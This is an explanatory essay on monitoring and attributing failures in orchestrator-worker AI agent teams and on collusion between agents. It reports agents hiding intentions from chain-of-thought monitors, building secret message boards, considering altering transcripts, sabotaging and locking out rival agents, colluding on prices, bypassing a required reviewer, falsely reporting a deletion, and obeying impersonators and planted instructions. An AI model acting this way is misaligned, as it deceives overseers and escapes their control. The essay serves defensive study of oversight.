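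The team's two extra detections were luck, because the monitor missed the guilty agent and happened to flag an innocent one. To bring the chance of a false alarm back to 1% per job, the monitor would have to flag only about one innocent transcript in 5,000. A monitor that flags so few innocent transcripts would usually miss more real attacks.

This comparison is somewhat unfair to teams. It assumes that a long transcript sets off no more false alarms than a short one. If false alarms depend on the number of actions the monitor reads, a single agent that took as many actions as the whole team would set off as many false alarms. The calculation also treats false alarms as independent. A strange but legitimate instruction copied into 50 briefs might set off 50 alarms in one job and none in the next, which is easier for a person to deal with than 50 unrelated alarms.

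Too many false alarms can make people dismiss the real ones. Anthropic found that reviewers had wrongly rejected some automated warnings about flawed training environments, so those environments stayed in use too long. A reviewer monitoring agents who has to check 410 flagged jobs to find one bad one is likely to make the same mistake.

### Faint clues in separate transcripts

Often no single transcript contains enough evidence to justify an alarm. In the bug fix, the reader agent's report might give no source for one requirement. The orchestrator's brief might include a condition the user never mentioned, and the coder might skip a relevant test. The coder's report might then omit a new network connection, and the releaser might publish earlier than planned. Each of these has innocent explanations.

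Suppose misconduct occurs in one job in 1,000, and each clue is four times as likely in a job with misconduct as in a job without it. The odds of misconduct before any clue are 1 to 999. If the clues are independent, each one multiplies the odds by four, so k clues give odds of 4ᵏ to 999.

| Clues found | Odds of misconduct | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 999 | 0.1% |
| 1 | 4 to 999 | 0.4% |
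| 3 | 64 to 999 | 6% |
| 5 | 1,024 to 999 | 51% |

One clue alone would not justify an alarm, but a monitor with access to all five should stop the release, since a short delay does far less harm than a 50% chance of publishing malicious code. Agent-level monitors could make this possible by passing on a suspicion score for every transcript, including those well below the alarm threshold.

The clues will rarely be fully independent. If the user wanted the fix quickly, haste alone could explain the skipped test, the short report and the early release, so together those three clues would be little stronger evidence than one. The factor of four is also hard to estimate because developers have few examples of real misconduct to learn from, but they could plant misbehaviour in test jobs and count how often each clue appears.

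A single agent's monitor would find any such clues together in one transcript. But three of the five clues in this example come from a brief or a report, which a single agent would not have written.

### How well monitors have performed

Much of the published work on monitoring is about single agents. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI used GPT-4o to look for cheating by a stronger model on programming tasks. GPT-4o caught about 95% of the cheating when it could read the agent's chain of thought and about 60% when it could see only the agent's actions. Delegation can remove the advantage of reading the chain of thought, as it did in OpenAI's July 2026 trial version, which did not let developers see the agents' reasoning.

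A chain of thought is also useful only while the model writes down its intentions. Baker and colleagues found that an agent penalised for stating an intention to cheat could learn to hide the intention and keep cheating. Anthropic tries to avoid training on chains of thought for this reason, but discovered in spring 2026 that it had accidentally done so in a fraction of its training runs. If all the workers in a team run a model that has learned to hide its intentions, reading more of their transcripts will help little.

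For multi-agent runs, the closest available figure to a detection rate comes from *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025), which introduced the MAST list of failures. Cemri, Pan and colleagues gave OpenAI's o1 model complete transcripts and a few worked examples, then compared its labels with those of human experts. o1 found 77% of the failures the experts had marked, and the experts had also marked 83% of the failures it reported. Together with its overall accuracy of 94%, these figures imply that o1 wrongly applied about 3% of the labels that did not fit. If errors were independent across the 14 labels, it would report at least one nonexistent failure in about a third of faultless runs.

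Those were ordinary failures by agents that had no reason to conceal them, and o1 is now an old model. Srinivasan and colleagues used a newer model to read transcripts, but it had access to the outcome of each run, which a monitor would not have during the run.

Monitors that cover the whole system during a job seem to be rare in practice. The Cooperative AI Foundation wrote in August 2026 that every current monitoring protocol it knew of examined each agent's transcript separately. Its essay cites work by Makins and colleagues in which this approach failed when the harm was spread across agents.

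Developers have begun to monitor more of what their agents do. Before the summer of 2026, Anthropic watched some high-risk evaluations in real time but generally ran automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards. Sampling works badly for teams of agents unless the developer samples whole jobs. If a reviewer picked 10% of all transcripts at random, the chance of getting all four transcripts from one bug fix would be one in 10,000. After the incidents, Anthropic built a classifier that looks for attempts to escape a test environment, blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. It also extended its after-the-fact transcript reviews to most of the other work its own staff do with its most advanced agents.

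The Fermat experiment applied both methods to a whole team, in sandboxes that Martin describes as having no internet access. It is good evidence that it is practical for a developer to check every action of 1,000 agents. It is weaker evidence about misconduct, because agents proving a theorem had less opportunity to do harm than a team with customers' data and release credentials would have. To measure the detection rate, a developer would have to plant misbehaving agents among the 1,000.

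System cards, the documents in which developers report their tests of a new model, contain little that would help someone oversee a team of agents. The only multi-agent evaluations the Cooperative AI Foundation found in them were Vending-Bench Arena, in which agents run competing businesses, and some basic tests of multi-agent capabilities in the card for Claude Opus 5. Tests like these measure how agents perform and behave, but an overseer also needs to know how often a monitor would catch a misbehaving worker.

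Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) goes further, with an appendix on how the company monitors its own use of its models. The appendix covers classifiers that block actions, reviews of code changes, and evaluations of the offline monitoring. A buyer comparing models should ask for such evaluations on delegated jobs, with separate detection rates for misbehaving workers and misbehaving orchestrators.

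### A proposed warning signal from hidden orchestrators

Workers do not always know that an orchestrator is directing them. In *Invisible Orchestrators Suppress Protective Behavior and Dissociate Power-Holders*, Fukui (2026) tested whether this matters, using 365 runs of groups of five Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents. Some groups had an announced leader, some a hidden orchestrator, and some no hierarchy. In the groups with a hidden orchestrator, the system sent the workers a summary of the discussion at set points, labelled as a change in team policy. Unlike an ordinary orchestrator, the hidden one did not assign tasks.

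The agents could speak to the group, whisper to one member, or write a private monologue that only the researcher could read. In the first part of the experiment, an automated system running a shared house made increasingly abusive demands of them. When the agents also had a long set of ethical instructions, 44% of the hidden orchestrators' actions were monologue.

| Role | Share of actions that were private monologue |
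|---|---|
| Hidden orchestrator | 44% |
| Workers under a hidden orchestrator | 11% |
| Visible leader | 22% |
| Workers under a visible leader | 5% |
| Members of a group without a leader | 6% |

In the second part, similar groups reviewed a software specification with three planted errors. Every group that received the faulty version found at least one error, and the detection rate for each error was at least 98%. Fukui concludes that monitoring only the output would miss changes in the agents' private behavior, and proposes the ratio of monologue to public speech as a warning signal.

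The proposal is easy to try, but the evidence for it is weak. The monologue and the reviews come from different tasks, so the study does not show that an agent withdrew into monologue while producing good work. The study scored the reviews by matching keywords, and this method also found at least one match in all 60 reviews of a specification without planted errors. Reviews of the faulty version contained many more matches, so the groups probably did find the errors, but the perfect score is weaker evidence of this than it seems.

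The hidden orchestrator's prompt could also explain the monologues. It said that the members did not know the orchestrator existed and could not directly see its statements, so the orchestrator had little reason to speak publicly. Fukui found the difference between orchestrators and workers only after looking at the data, and did not test whether a high ratio predicts harm. All the main results come from one model.

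In this experiment, the ratio mainly distinguished one role from another. An orchestrator planning a difficult job may reason more than its workers, and an alarm based on the ratio would then go off in every healthy team. A more promising alarm would compare an orchestrator's ratio with its own past ratios on similar jobs, and treat a sudden rise as weak evidence to combine with other evidence.

### Agents that monitor each other

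Workers see things that an outside monitor may overlook, so an overseer could ask them to report misconduct. *How to control an agent swarm* (Krishnan, 2026) includes such whistleblowing among the ways to control large groups of agents. This requires that workers can reach a person directly. In a strict hub-and-spoke system, workers can report only to the orchestrator, which may be the agent at fault or may omit the warning from its summary.

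Agents may also be reluctant to use a channel for reporting other agents. None of the agents in the OpenAI attack is known to have reported the others. The Cooperative AI Foundation suggests one possible reason, which is that agents probably found the secret message board only if they were already looking for ways to cheat, so the agents most likely to report it never saw it. That explanation would not apply to workers that come across misconduct while doing an assigned task.

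OpenAI believes that training agents to work as subagents under an orchestrator played an important part in making them defer to other agents. Training a worker to follow its brief reliably may therefore make it less likely to report an orchestrator that gives an improper one. Developers could test this by having an orchestrator issue improper briefs and counting how many workers refuse, comply or tell a person.

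Adding potential informers helps less when they all run the same model. Suppose four workers each notice a problem and each has a 20% chance of reporting it. If they decide independently, the chance of at least one report is 1 − 0.8⁴, or 59%. If they are copies that all respond the same way, it stays at 20%.

A dedicated monitor has the same weakness if it shares a model with the agents it watches. A web page that misleads the reader agent could also mislead the monitor when the monitor reads it in the transcript. The Cooperative AI Foundation recommends always using a different model as the monitor, which it describes as usual practice, and ideally one from a different model family, which is less common. Mao and colleagues' results on corrections from related models also support this recommendation.

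A different model can be a useful monitor even if it is weaker than the agent. GPT-4o caught most of the cheating by a more capable agent, but that result depended on a readable chain of thought, and a weak monitor might misjudge a subtle change to a complicated program. A developer could use a cheap model from another family to read everything and a stronger one to check only the jobs that the first flags as suspicious.

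Reports from agents need checking as well. A comment on the bug page could persuade the reader agent that the coder is malicious, and if the system stopped the coder automatically, a stranger could halt the release. It would be safer for the system to pause the job and send a person the evidence behind the report, with the name of the worker that made the accusation and the text it had read.

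## Finding which agent caused a failure

A person who learns that the bug fix is leaking users' data has to find out which step led to the leak, which agent should have prevented it, and which person authorised the release. For example, the reader agent may have passed on the planted request, the releaser may have skipped a test its brief required, and the user may have approved the release without knowing what the new version contained.

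| Question | Single agent | Orchestrator-worker team |
|---|---|---|
| Which step led to the outcome? | Search one transcript | Search several transcripts and follow the briefs and reports between them |
| Which agent should have prevented it? | The only agent | Compare what each brief required with what each agent could see |
| Which person authorised the action? | Find who gave the agent its task and credentials | Trace the permission from the worker through the orchestrator to a person |

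### The decisive error

Most research on attribution looks for the decisive error, which is the earliest step in a failed run where replacing the action with a correct one, then letting the agents continue by themselves, would have led to success. The agent that acted at that step is the responsible agent.

In the leak, the reader agent's report listed the outside address as a requirement of the fix. Without that line, the coder would have had no reason to add the connection. Correcting the coder's edit would also have prevented the leak, but the report came earlier, so it is the decisive error.

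The definition does not specify what counts as a correct action. A more careful orchestrator might have included a warning in its brief telling the reader agent to ignore requests from strangers. If a correct brief would have included that warning, omitting it was the decisive error. A better first brief could have prevented almost any failure, so whoever assigns blame needs a standard for what each agent could reasonably have known at the time.

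### How often AI models find the step

Researchers at Pennsylvania State University, Duke University and several other institutions released the first benchmark for this task, Who&When, in 2025. It contains 184 failed runs in which experts marked the responsible agent and the decisive step. An algorithm assembled the agent teams in 126 of the runs, and the other 58 came mainly from Magentic-One, an orchestrator-worker system.

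Three methods used a language model to find the agent and step that caused a failure. One gave the model the whole log at once, another showed it one step at a time until it reported an error, and the third had it repeatedly choose the half of the log it judged to contain the error. The best accuracies were 53.5% for the agent and 14.2% for the exact step.

*CoEvo-RSI* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared newer methods on the same benchmark. The table shows some of the results for the 58 hand-built runs.

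| Method | Correct agent | Correct step |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, asked directly | 60.3% | 12.1% |
| Qwen3.8-Max, asked directly | 50.0% | 12.1% |
| MiniMax-2.5 with FALAT, which searches the dependencies between steps | 66.3% | 25.9% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, before training | 37.9% | 15.5% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, after training by Su and colleagues | 68.4% | 29.3% |

Su and colleagues trained their small model on examples of its own correct diagnoses, drawn from 3,400 failures with known causes. Over ten rounds, another model rewrote the software that guided the small model's search. Much of the training data came from *AgenTracer* (2026), which produces labelled failures by replaying failed runs with changes and by deliberately adding errors.

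Training and structured searches have roughly doubled the 2025 step accuracy, but the best method still misses the exact step in seven runs out of ten. It leads FALAT by about two of the 58 runs, so more data could easily reverse their order. On the 126 runs from teams assembled by an algorithm, a different method that used GPT-5 had the best step accuracy, at 47.6%.

Models do much better on planted errors. *Who&When Pro* (2026) contains 12,326 failures, each made by exactly replaying the start of a successful run and then planting an error. According to *ReCast* (2026), the benchmark keeps a planted error only if it makes the run fail, so the label doesn't depend on an annotator's opinion. Qwen3.8-Max found the right step in 72.4% of Who&When Pro's multi-agent text runs, six times its accuracy on the hand-built runs in Who&When. Planted errors may be easier to notice than natural ones,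 and some of Who&When's labels may be wrong. A developer who tests an attribution tool only on planted errors will probably overestimate how well it works on natural ones.

It is unclear whether the faulty step is easier to find in a single agent's run. Su and colleagues excluded single-agent runs from their test because attribution was "nearly saturated" on them, but they gave no figures, and naming the agent is trivial when there is only one. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) included 44 failures of a single programming agent, SWE-Agent, alongside failures of teams. Its main method found the faulty step in 29.6% of SWE-Agent's failures and 30.8% of Magentic-One's. The two systems did different jobs, so the comparison is not controlled, but it gives little reason to expect that merging a team into one agent would make the faulty step easy to find.

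### Fuller records and reruns

The Who&When dataset recorded what agents wrote but not what they received. Chen and colleagues judged that, for at least 21% of its failures, a developer could not reliably identify the cause from these logs. They therefore built TraceElephant, a benchmark of 220 failures with complete records, including every agent's inputs, tool logs and configuration.

| What the investigating model could see | Correct agent | Correct step |
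|---|---|---|
| Agents' outputs only | 54% | 17% |
| Outputs and configuration | 56% | 19% |
| Outputs and inputs | 57% | 23% |
| Complete record | 66% | 30% |

In an orchestrator-worker system, a worker's inputs include its brief, so encrypting the briefs hides the kind of evidence that raised accuracy here. OpenAI's trial version encrypted them.

The investigating model in these tests also had the correct answer to the task. Without that answer, step accuracy on complete records fell from 30% to 26%. The lower figure is more realistic for a research job whose answer nobody knows yet.

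Chen and colleagues let the investigating model restart a run at a suspected step and see what happened with a different action. This raised step accuracy only from 30.3% to 33.3%, perhaps because a rerun can confirm a correct guess but does little to help the model make one.

*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) uses reruns to score a diagnosis without expert labels. The paper covers 62 failures by single agents in the simulated back office of an online shop. A second model reads a failed run, chooses one step and proposes one replacement action. Five times, the software restores the exact state before that step, inserts the new action and lets the original agent continue. It also runs five continuations with the original action, because an agent sometimes succeeds on a second try. The score is the success rate with the new action minus the success rate with the original one. If the agent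 succeeds in three of the five runs with the new action and none with the original, the diagnosis scores 60 points.

Grok 4.7 had the highest average of 13 models, 51.3 points, but no difference between any two models was statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. Models can repair about half of the failures in this test but rarely identify the exact step in Who&When, perhaps partly because any fix that works counts here, while only one step counts as correct in a labelled benchmark. The tasks are too different to compare the numbers directly.

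A model that diagnoses failures well may not be good at preventing them. Canale and Soulis also had five models monitor runs in progress and let them replace one action before it took effect. GPT-6.1 Sol was among the best at diagnosing failures afterwards but the worst at preventing them. Developers should therefore test a model's live monitoring separately from its diagnosis of past failures.

*Causal Agent Replay* (2026) has the same agent choose again at a given step and measures how much the outcomes change. This can identify an unlucky choice, but it would miss a mistake that the agent makes every time, because the new choice would be just as bad. Substituting an action from outside the agent would expose that mistake.

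Using reruns to test every step of a 100-step job, with five corrected and five original continuations per step, would take 1,000 partial runs. For a team of agents, the software would also have to restore every agent's context and the shared files before each rerun, and it could not undo a public release.

When an exact replay is impossible, developers can still repeat the whole job and compare the runs. In *InconLens*, Yan, Wen and colleagues (2026) designed a tool for this after interviewing five developers of multi-agent systems. The tool lines up runs of a centrally orchestrated system by shared milestones, such as the point at which each run has identified the bug. The developer looks for the first milestone where failed and successful runs differ, then opens the original logs. In the bug fix, the comparison might show that the reader agent's report contained the outside address only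 in the failed runs.

### When any of several corrections would have worked

Suppose the bug fix relies on a faulty outside library. The coder skips a test, and the releaser later skips another. Running either test would have exposed the fault and stopped the release. Under the decisive-error definition, the coder is responsible for the failure only because it acted first.

Chen and colleagues' definition can give the opposite answer. If a later agent has the job of catching an earlier mistake, they treat the failure as recoverable until that agent misses it. They would therefore blame the releaser when its brief requires a test. The choice between the two definitions depends partly on whether the developer wants to improve the coder's work or the final check.

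Experts disagree in practice too. Before Chen and colleagues' annotators discussed uncertain cases, their agreement on Krippendorff's alpha was 0.72 for which agent caused the failure and 0.64 for which step did, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance-level agreement. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) accounts for such disagreement by treating attribution as open to several valid answers, and its 289 cases include the annotators' reasons. An overseer could similarly ask an investigating model to list every step whose correction would have prevented the failure, instead of choosing one.

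The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result, can turn a list of the agents' mistakes into shares of blame. The calculation starts with a job in which every agent acted correctly and adds the actual mistakes one at a time until the job fails. A mistake's share is the fraction of all possible orders in which adding that mistake makes the job fail.

In the example with two skipped tests, the failure occurs only when both the coder's and the releaser's mistakes are present. If the mistakes are added one at a time, the failure appears when the second is added. The second mistake is the releaser's in one order and the coder's in the other, so each agent gets half the blame. The table adds two variations.

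| What went wrong | Decisive error | Shapley shares |
|---|---|---|
| A library has a fault, and the coder and the releaser each skip a test | The coder's skipped test | Coder 1/2, releaser 1/2 |
| The coder writes the fault itself, and both agents skip a test | The coder's faulty edit | Coder 2/3, releaser 1/3 |
| Two reader agents pass on a planted request, and the coder obeys it without checking what the user asked for | The coder's edit | Coder 2/3, each reader agent 1/6 |

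In the last row, correcting one reader agent would change nothing, because the other's report would still mislead the coder. A search for the decisive error would therefore miss both reader agents. The Shapley calculation assigns them a third of the blame together, because each reader agent's mistake completes the failure in one of the six possible orders, and the coder's mistake completes it in the other four.

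*Causal Agent Replay* includes a Shapley estimate for steps that interact. An exact calculation quickly requires a lot of computation, since ten mistakes have 1,024 combinations, each of which may need several reruns. The shares measure only how much each mistake contributed. A releaser whose brief included an instruction to skip the test would still get half of the blame in the first row, although the orchestrator that wrote the brief deserves it. In a single-agent system, all the shares belong to one agent, but a developer could still use them to decide which mistakes to fix first.

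### What giving one agent authority changes

In the experiments on sepsis programs, agents in a team often left problems to each other. *Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making* studies a related problem, in which several agents share responsibility for one outcome. It counts an agent as responsible if, at some point, that agent could have prevented the outcome whatever the others did. Responsibility is diffuse if at least two agents meet that test for the same outcome.

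If a coder agent and a releaser agent can each veto publishing a finished version and neither does, both are responsible for the release. Pavel Naumov and Jia Tao prove that a decision procedure can rule out shared responsibility only if it is an "elected dictatorship", meaning that every path the decision can take reaches a point where one agent alone can choose any of the possible outcomes. With only two agents, one of them must have that power from the start.

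An agent that can secure either outcome is not always solely responsible for the result. In a simplified model of the US legislative process, Congress has this power because it can kill a bill at the outset, or pass it and then override a veto. But if the President vetoes a bill and Congress fails to override the veto, both are responsible for the bill's failure, because each could have made it law.

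The software team could make responsibility for the bug fix clear by letting the releaser alone decide whether to publish, with the coder only reporting its test results. But this removes the coder's veto, which is a safeguard. If each agent independently misses 20% of faults, only 4% get through when either agent can veto a release, compared with 20% when the releaser decides alone and ignores the coder's report. A person with a stop button is also responsible under this definition, so an overseer who wants several ways to stop a release has to accept some shared responsibility.

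The proof assumes that agents act in turn and know everything the others have done, which is rarely true of an orchestrator's workers. In *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making*, Naumov and Tao study the opposite problem, where no single agent is responsible for an outcome. With full information, only an elected dictatorship rules out such outcomes, but with incomplete information the conditions are more complicated. Giving the final decision to the releaser is therefore of limited use unless the releaser also receives the test results and the user's original request.

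### Tracing an action to a person

To connect an action to a person, an investigator needs to know which agent acted and who gave it permission. Separate credentials help identify the agent. If only the releaser's key can publish the program, the publishing service's log identifies the releaser. If all the workers share one key, the log shows only that one of them published the fix, and the investigator has to rely on the framework's record to find out which.

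Signed delegation helps with the second. A digital signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but that others can check. In the bug fix, it could work as follows:

1. The user approves a signed token that lets the orchestrator publish one update to one product before morning.
2. The orchestrator exchanges it for a narrower token that names the user, the releaser and the permitted action.
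3. The publishing service checks the signature and the limits, publishes the update and stores the token with its log.

A single agent needs only the first token. In a team, each layer of workers adds a token exchange, and if the record is missing at any layer, the work can't be traced back to the user.

OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange, an internet standard from 2020, already provides fields for the user, the agent now acting and the earlier agents in the chain. But a service must not use the fields for earlier agents to decide whether to allow an action. Standards specifically for AI agents are at an earlier stage. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology announced an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026, with agent identity, authorisation and security among its priorities.

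Even a complete chain of tokens shows only who gave permission to whom. The planted request reached the releaser through reports and briefs, so the tokens would list the user, the orchestrator and the releaser, but not the reader agent that passed the request on. The leak would have the user's valid authorisation even though the user never wanted it. A token could also contain a fingerprint of the exact version the user approved, which would prevent a later substitution but would not help if the user approved the malicious version without reading it.

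*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) shows how agents can go wrong when they rely on a conversation to judge who has authority. Twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to mislead six OpenClaw agents that had email, a chat service and command-line access. Each agent had an owner, and no orchestrator directed them. The study looked for weaknesses but did not estimate how often they occur.

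One researcher changed their display name to that of an agent's owner. In the original channel, the agent noticed that the account's permanent ID had not changed and refused to obey. In a new private channel, it had no record of the earlier attempt and accepted the impostor as its owner. It then deleted its memory and configuration files at the impostor's request and accepted a new administrator. Requiring signed instructions would have exposed the impostor, who did not have the owner's key. A new worker in an orchestrator-worker system could be similarly vulnerable because it starts without the history that might make a claim of authority look suspicious.

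Signatures would have helped less in another case. A researcher persuaded an agent to keep a link to a web page of rules that the researcher could edit, and later added harmful instructions. The agent, whose credentials were genuine, followed them, removing people from a chat server and trying to persuade other agents to shut down. To trace those actions to the researcher, an investigator would need the version of the page that the agent read and a record of who had edited it.

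The agents also falsely reported success. A researcher who was not its owner asked one agent to delete an email containing a secret. The agent had no tool for deleting email, so after the researcher twice approved a drastic solution, it reset its local email account and reported that the secret was gone. The owner then found the email still in the mailbox on the provider's website. The agent carried out the harmful step, but the researcher who approved it had no authority to do so, and the owner had given the agent enough access to break its own email.

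An orchestrator that received this report would probably have marked the task complete, and an investigator who trusted it would have looked for the failure in the wrong place. Records from outside the team help guard against such mistakes. They also help guard against altered transcripts, since agents in the OpenAI attack had looked into altering them. For the bug fix, the investigator should compare the releaser's report with the publishing service's log and the version that users received.

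## Collusion and conflict between agents

Suppose the investigator finds that the coder and the releaser each skipped a test that would have exposed the leak. The remedy depends on whether they acted together, which splitting the blame between them doesn't show. If the coder asked the releaser to skip the test, the software team should close the channel they used, but that wouldn't help if both agents run the same model and each misjudged the test.

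### Three ways a group can fail

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025) sorts group failures by the agents' goals and by whether people want the agents to cooperate. Miscoordination occurs when agents have the same goal but choose incompatible actions. In one simulation, a model trained on American driving rules pulled over to the right for emergency vehicles, while one trained on Indian rules pulled over to the left. They failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 runs, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training.

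Conflict occurs when agents have partly different goals and end up with a worse result than one they could have agreed on. Collusion is cooperation that people don't want, usually secret and at somebody else's expense. Hammond and colleagues point out that it can be hard to say that a simple AI system intends to collude. This difficulty does not arise if collusion is defined as coordination that the agents' instructions or overseers do not permit.

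Workers under an orchestrator should cooperate on most of the job, unlike competing firms, whose agreements are suspect because they have no good reason to discuss prices. A monitor that treated every arrangement between workers as misconduct would raise constant false alarms. Independence matters most between agents that check each other, such as a coder and its reviewer.

### Collusion or coincidence

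Agents can collude explicitly, by agreeing in messages, or tacitly, by adjusting to each other's behaviour without an agreement. They can also hide messages in ordinary-looking text, which is called steganography. Agents can also make matching choices without influencing each other, which is a correlated failure. Any of these could explain the skipped tests.

| Explanation | What happened | Evidence for it |
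|---|---|---|
| Explicit collusion | The coder left a note in a shared file asking the releaser to skip the test, and the releaser agreed | The note itself; the releaser runs the test when it can't open the file |
| Tacit collusion | Over many jobs, each agent learned that it could skip tests as long as the other did too | No agreement in any transcript; one agent resumes testing when the other does |
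| Hidden communication | A harmless-looking phrase in the coder's report told the releaser to skip the test | The releaser runs the test when somebody rewords the report |
| Correlated failure | Both agents run the same model, and each judged the test unnecessary | Each agent still skips the test when its partner is replaced or absent |

The transcripts may settle the explicit case. For the others, a developer has to rerun the job many times with one thing changed, because agents' choices vary from run to run. If both agents skip the test in 60% of ordinary runs and in 30% of runs with a reworded report, the developer would need about 40 runs of each version for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Even then, a negative result isn't conclusive, because some hidden signals survive paraphrasing (Rose, Cullen and colleagues, 2026, *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*).

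Tacit collusion doesn't require advanced AI. German petrol stations began to adopt pricing algorithms widely in 2017. Hammond and colleagues cite research in which adoption raised margins by 28% in markets with two stations. The algorithms appear to have learned to keep prices high without exchanging messages.

### Anthropic's experiments with peers

In August 2026, Anthropic published experiments that produced collusion, miscoordination and conflict. The agents in them were peers, with no orchestrator to direct them.

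The collusion occurred in a simulated market where three to eight agents bought the same product at the same wholesale price, sold it, and each tried to maximise its own profits. When the agents had a private channel, they began to collude almost at once, and by the third round they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices. One agent wrote in the first round that a price war "just burns everyone's margin". When Anthropic removed every direct channel, the agents still matched each other's prices to the penny by reading a public listings board.

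Matching prices alone would be weak evidence of collusion. Sellers with identical costs should also charge the same price when they compete hard, but that price should be close to cost. Copies of one model might choose the same high price without watching each other. An experimenter could separate these explanations by hiding the listings board, or by replacing one seller with a program that always undercuts the rest, and seeing whether the AI sellers change their prices.

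Anthropic discusses the market under the heading of conformity, because agents that share a model and similar contexts tend to act alike. In an early version of its game-building experiment, 18 of 30 agents chose the same name for a code branch. In another test, agents that shared a system with limited capacity for running jobs flooded it with requests. In one run, they sent 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117. Acting alike can also end cooperation. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which players do best overall by cooperating but can each gain by betraying the others, all the agents switched to betrayal at the same time and lost most of their reward.

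The miscoordination came from groups failing to pool what they knew. Four agents discussed a decision with two options, such as which candidate to hire, and then voted. The facts all four knew favoured the worse option, but each agent also had private facts that together favoured the better one. Anthropic ran 400 discussions per model. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose the better option about 85% of the time, compared with 17% to 36% for groups running other models, which is worse than chance. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time, so the groups' difficulty was in sharing the facts and giving them enough weight.

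Anthropic based the conflict on behaviour it had seen in real use. Three agents running the same model each had to rewrite one program in a different language, and none knew at first that the others existed. Over four hours, they came to treat each other as saboteurs. They disabled each other's accounts, ran scripts that repeatedly shut down rival processes, and disguised their own code as another agent's. An Opus 4.8 agent planned to make one of the shutdown scripts look like a system health monitor.

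Each model went through this conflict 120 times. Mythos 5 agents reached a truce in 98% of runs, though some first locked the others out and later restored their access. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or reached no settlement.

A truce can also be a problem for an overseer. In many of the peaceful runs, the agents cleaned up their malicious code and asked for a person to intervene, which is probably what their users would have wanted. But in several Mythos 5 runs, the agents ended the sabotage by holding a contest to see which language made the program run fastest, which settled a question that belonged to their users. The losers then abandoned their own instructions and handed the program to the winner, the Rust agent, which had looked for measures that would seem neutral but favour Rust.

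### What an orchestrator with authority would change

A single orchestrator would probably have prevented the conflict over the program if all three instructions had passed through it. It could have noticed that they were incompatible and asked the users which language they wanted before any worker started. This would not have worked if three departments had each run their own orchestrator on the same program, because the conflict would then have been between the orchestrators.

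Authority that exists only in a prompt, like the chief executive's in Anthropic's game-building test, would probably not be enough. At least some of the agents in the conflict had administrator rights on the shared machine, and any agent with those rights could have locked out a nominal leader. A worker would find it much harder to overrule an orchestrator if only the orchestrator could approve changes to the live program.

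An orchestrator that received every private fact would be in the same position as the single agent that was nearly always right. But the workers' short reports could easily omit a fact that only one worker knows and that contradicts the apparent consensus. The orchestrator could make such omissions less likely by asking each worker to list the evidence against its own recommendation.

An orchestrator would also need to recognise unreliable reports. In another of Anthropic's experiments, one agent relied on reports from four scripted scouts, much as an orchestrator relies on reports from its workers, to make 10 to 15 decisions, such as which route to take. One scout sometimes lied, but the reports overlapped enough to expose a lie. As the lies became more frequent, Mythos 5 still chose correctly about 85% of the time, while the Sonnet models fell to about 62%. A weaker orchestrator may therefore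 accept a false report that a stronger one would catch.

In the market, a common orchestrator that set prices for every seller would make matters worse, because it could raise them all without the sellers having to agree on anything. Competition lawyers use the term "hub-and-spoke cartel" for rivals that coordinate through a shared supplier or other intermediary. Agents that are meant to compete should therefore not share an orchestrator.

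### What a hub removes and what it leaves

In a hub-and-spoke topology, workers exchange messages only with the orchestrator. Eight workers that could all message each other directly would have 28 channels between them. With an orchestrator at the hub, a monitor has to read only eight channels, one for each worker.

Workers can still influence each other through shared files and through reports that the orchestrator copies into briefs, although an orchestrator that rewords a report may accidentally destroy a hidden signal. Coordination that comes from workers sharing a model is harder to prevent. If 18 of 30 agents independently choose the same branch name, two workers might also choose the same place to leave and look for notes without ever agreeing on one. Removing the permitted channels doesn't always stop agents from communicating, since OpenAI's isolated agents built their own message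 board in July 2026.

*The Helpful Agent Problem* (Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein, 2026) tested agents that were supposed to coordinate only through a hub. Two agents had separate tasks, and each owned some of the files. An agent that needed a change to the other's file had to ask a reviewer, a simple program that did not assign work. After two practice tasks, the reviewer became unavailable for the next ten. The file's owner could still make the change, although its instructions required changes for others to go through the reviewer.

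Although the agents had no shared reward, owners across four models made an unreviewed change for the other agent in 47% of tasks. About half of these changes followed a direct request. In the rest, the owner saw a request addressed to the reviewer and acted on it. Some tasks were designed so that the obvious change would break a service belonging to an absent team. Overall, 44% of the unreviewed changes in those tasks broke the service, even though a safe alternative always existed. Claude Sonnet 5.5 nearly always found the safe alternative.

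Choudhury and colleagues then changed the rules and channels for GPT-6-Luna, in 20 series of tasks per condition.

| Condition | Tasks with an unreviewed favour |
|---|---|
| Standard set-up | 86% |
| Agents told to send requests only to the reviewer | 61% |
| No shared channel | 20% |
| Agents told to edit only what their own task needs | 0% |

Telling agents where to send requests did not stop owners from volunteering, because owners could still read the requests. Removing the shared channel ended all volunteering, and every remaining favour followed a direct request. A strict hub-and-spoke system also blocks direct requests, so it might have prevented those favours.

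The rule against editing anything outside one's own task was the most effective, but it also prevented agents from finishing any task that required a favour. An overseer who wants agents to respect a reviewer should make sure the reviewer is available, or tell blocked agents to stop and report the delay.

The agents bypassed oversight out of helpfulness, not bad intentions, so a monitor that looks for plots or secrecy could miss the bypass. A better check would compare each file edit with the task assigned to the agent that made it.

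### How often agents plan to collude and how often they do

*Colosseum* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) measured collusion in cooperative teams, using simulated jobs such as dividing up software tickets. In the main experiment, two agents had a private channel as well as the public one. The private channel's description was neutral, and the agents' instructions did not mention collusion. Another version told the two agents to maximise their joint reward.

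A language model rated the messages from 0 (no evidence of collusion) to 5 (collusion central to the discussion). A separate measure, coalition advantage, measured whether the pair's actions got them closer to their best possible rewards than the other agents got to theirs. The baseline was the same team without a private channel.

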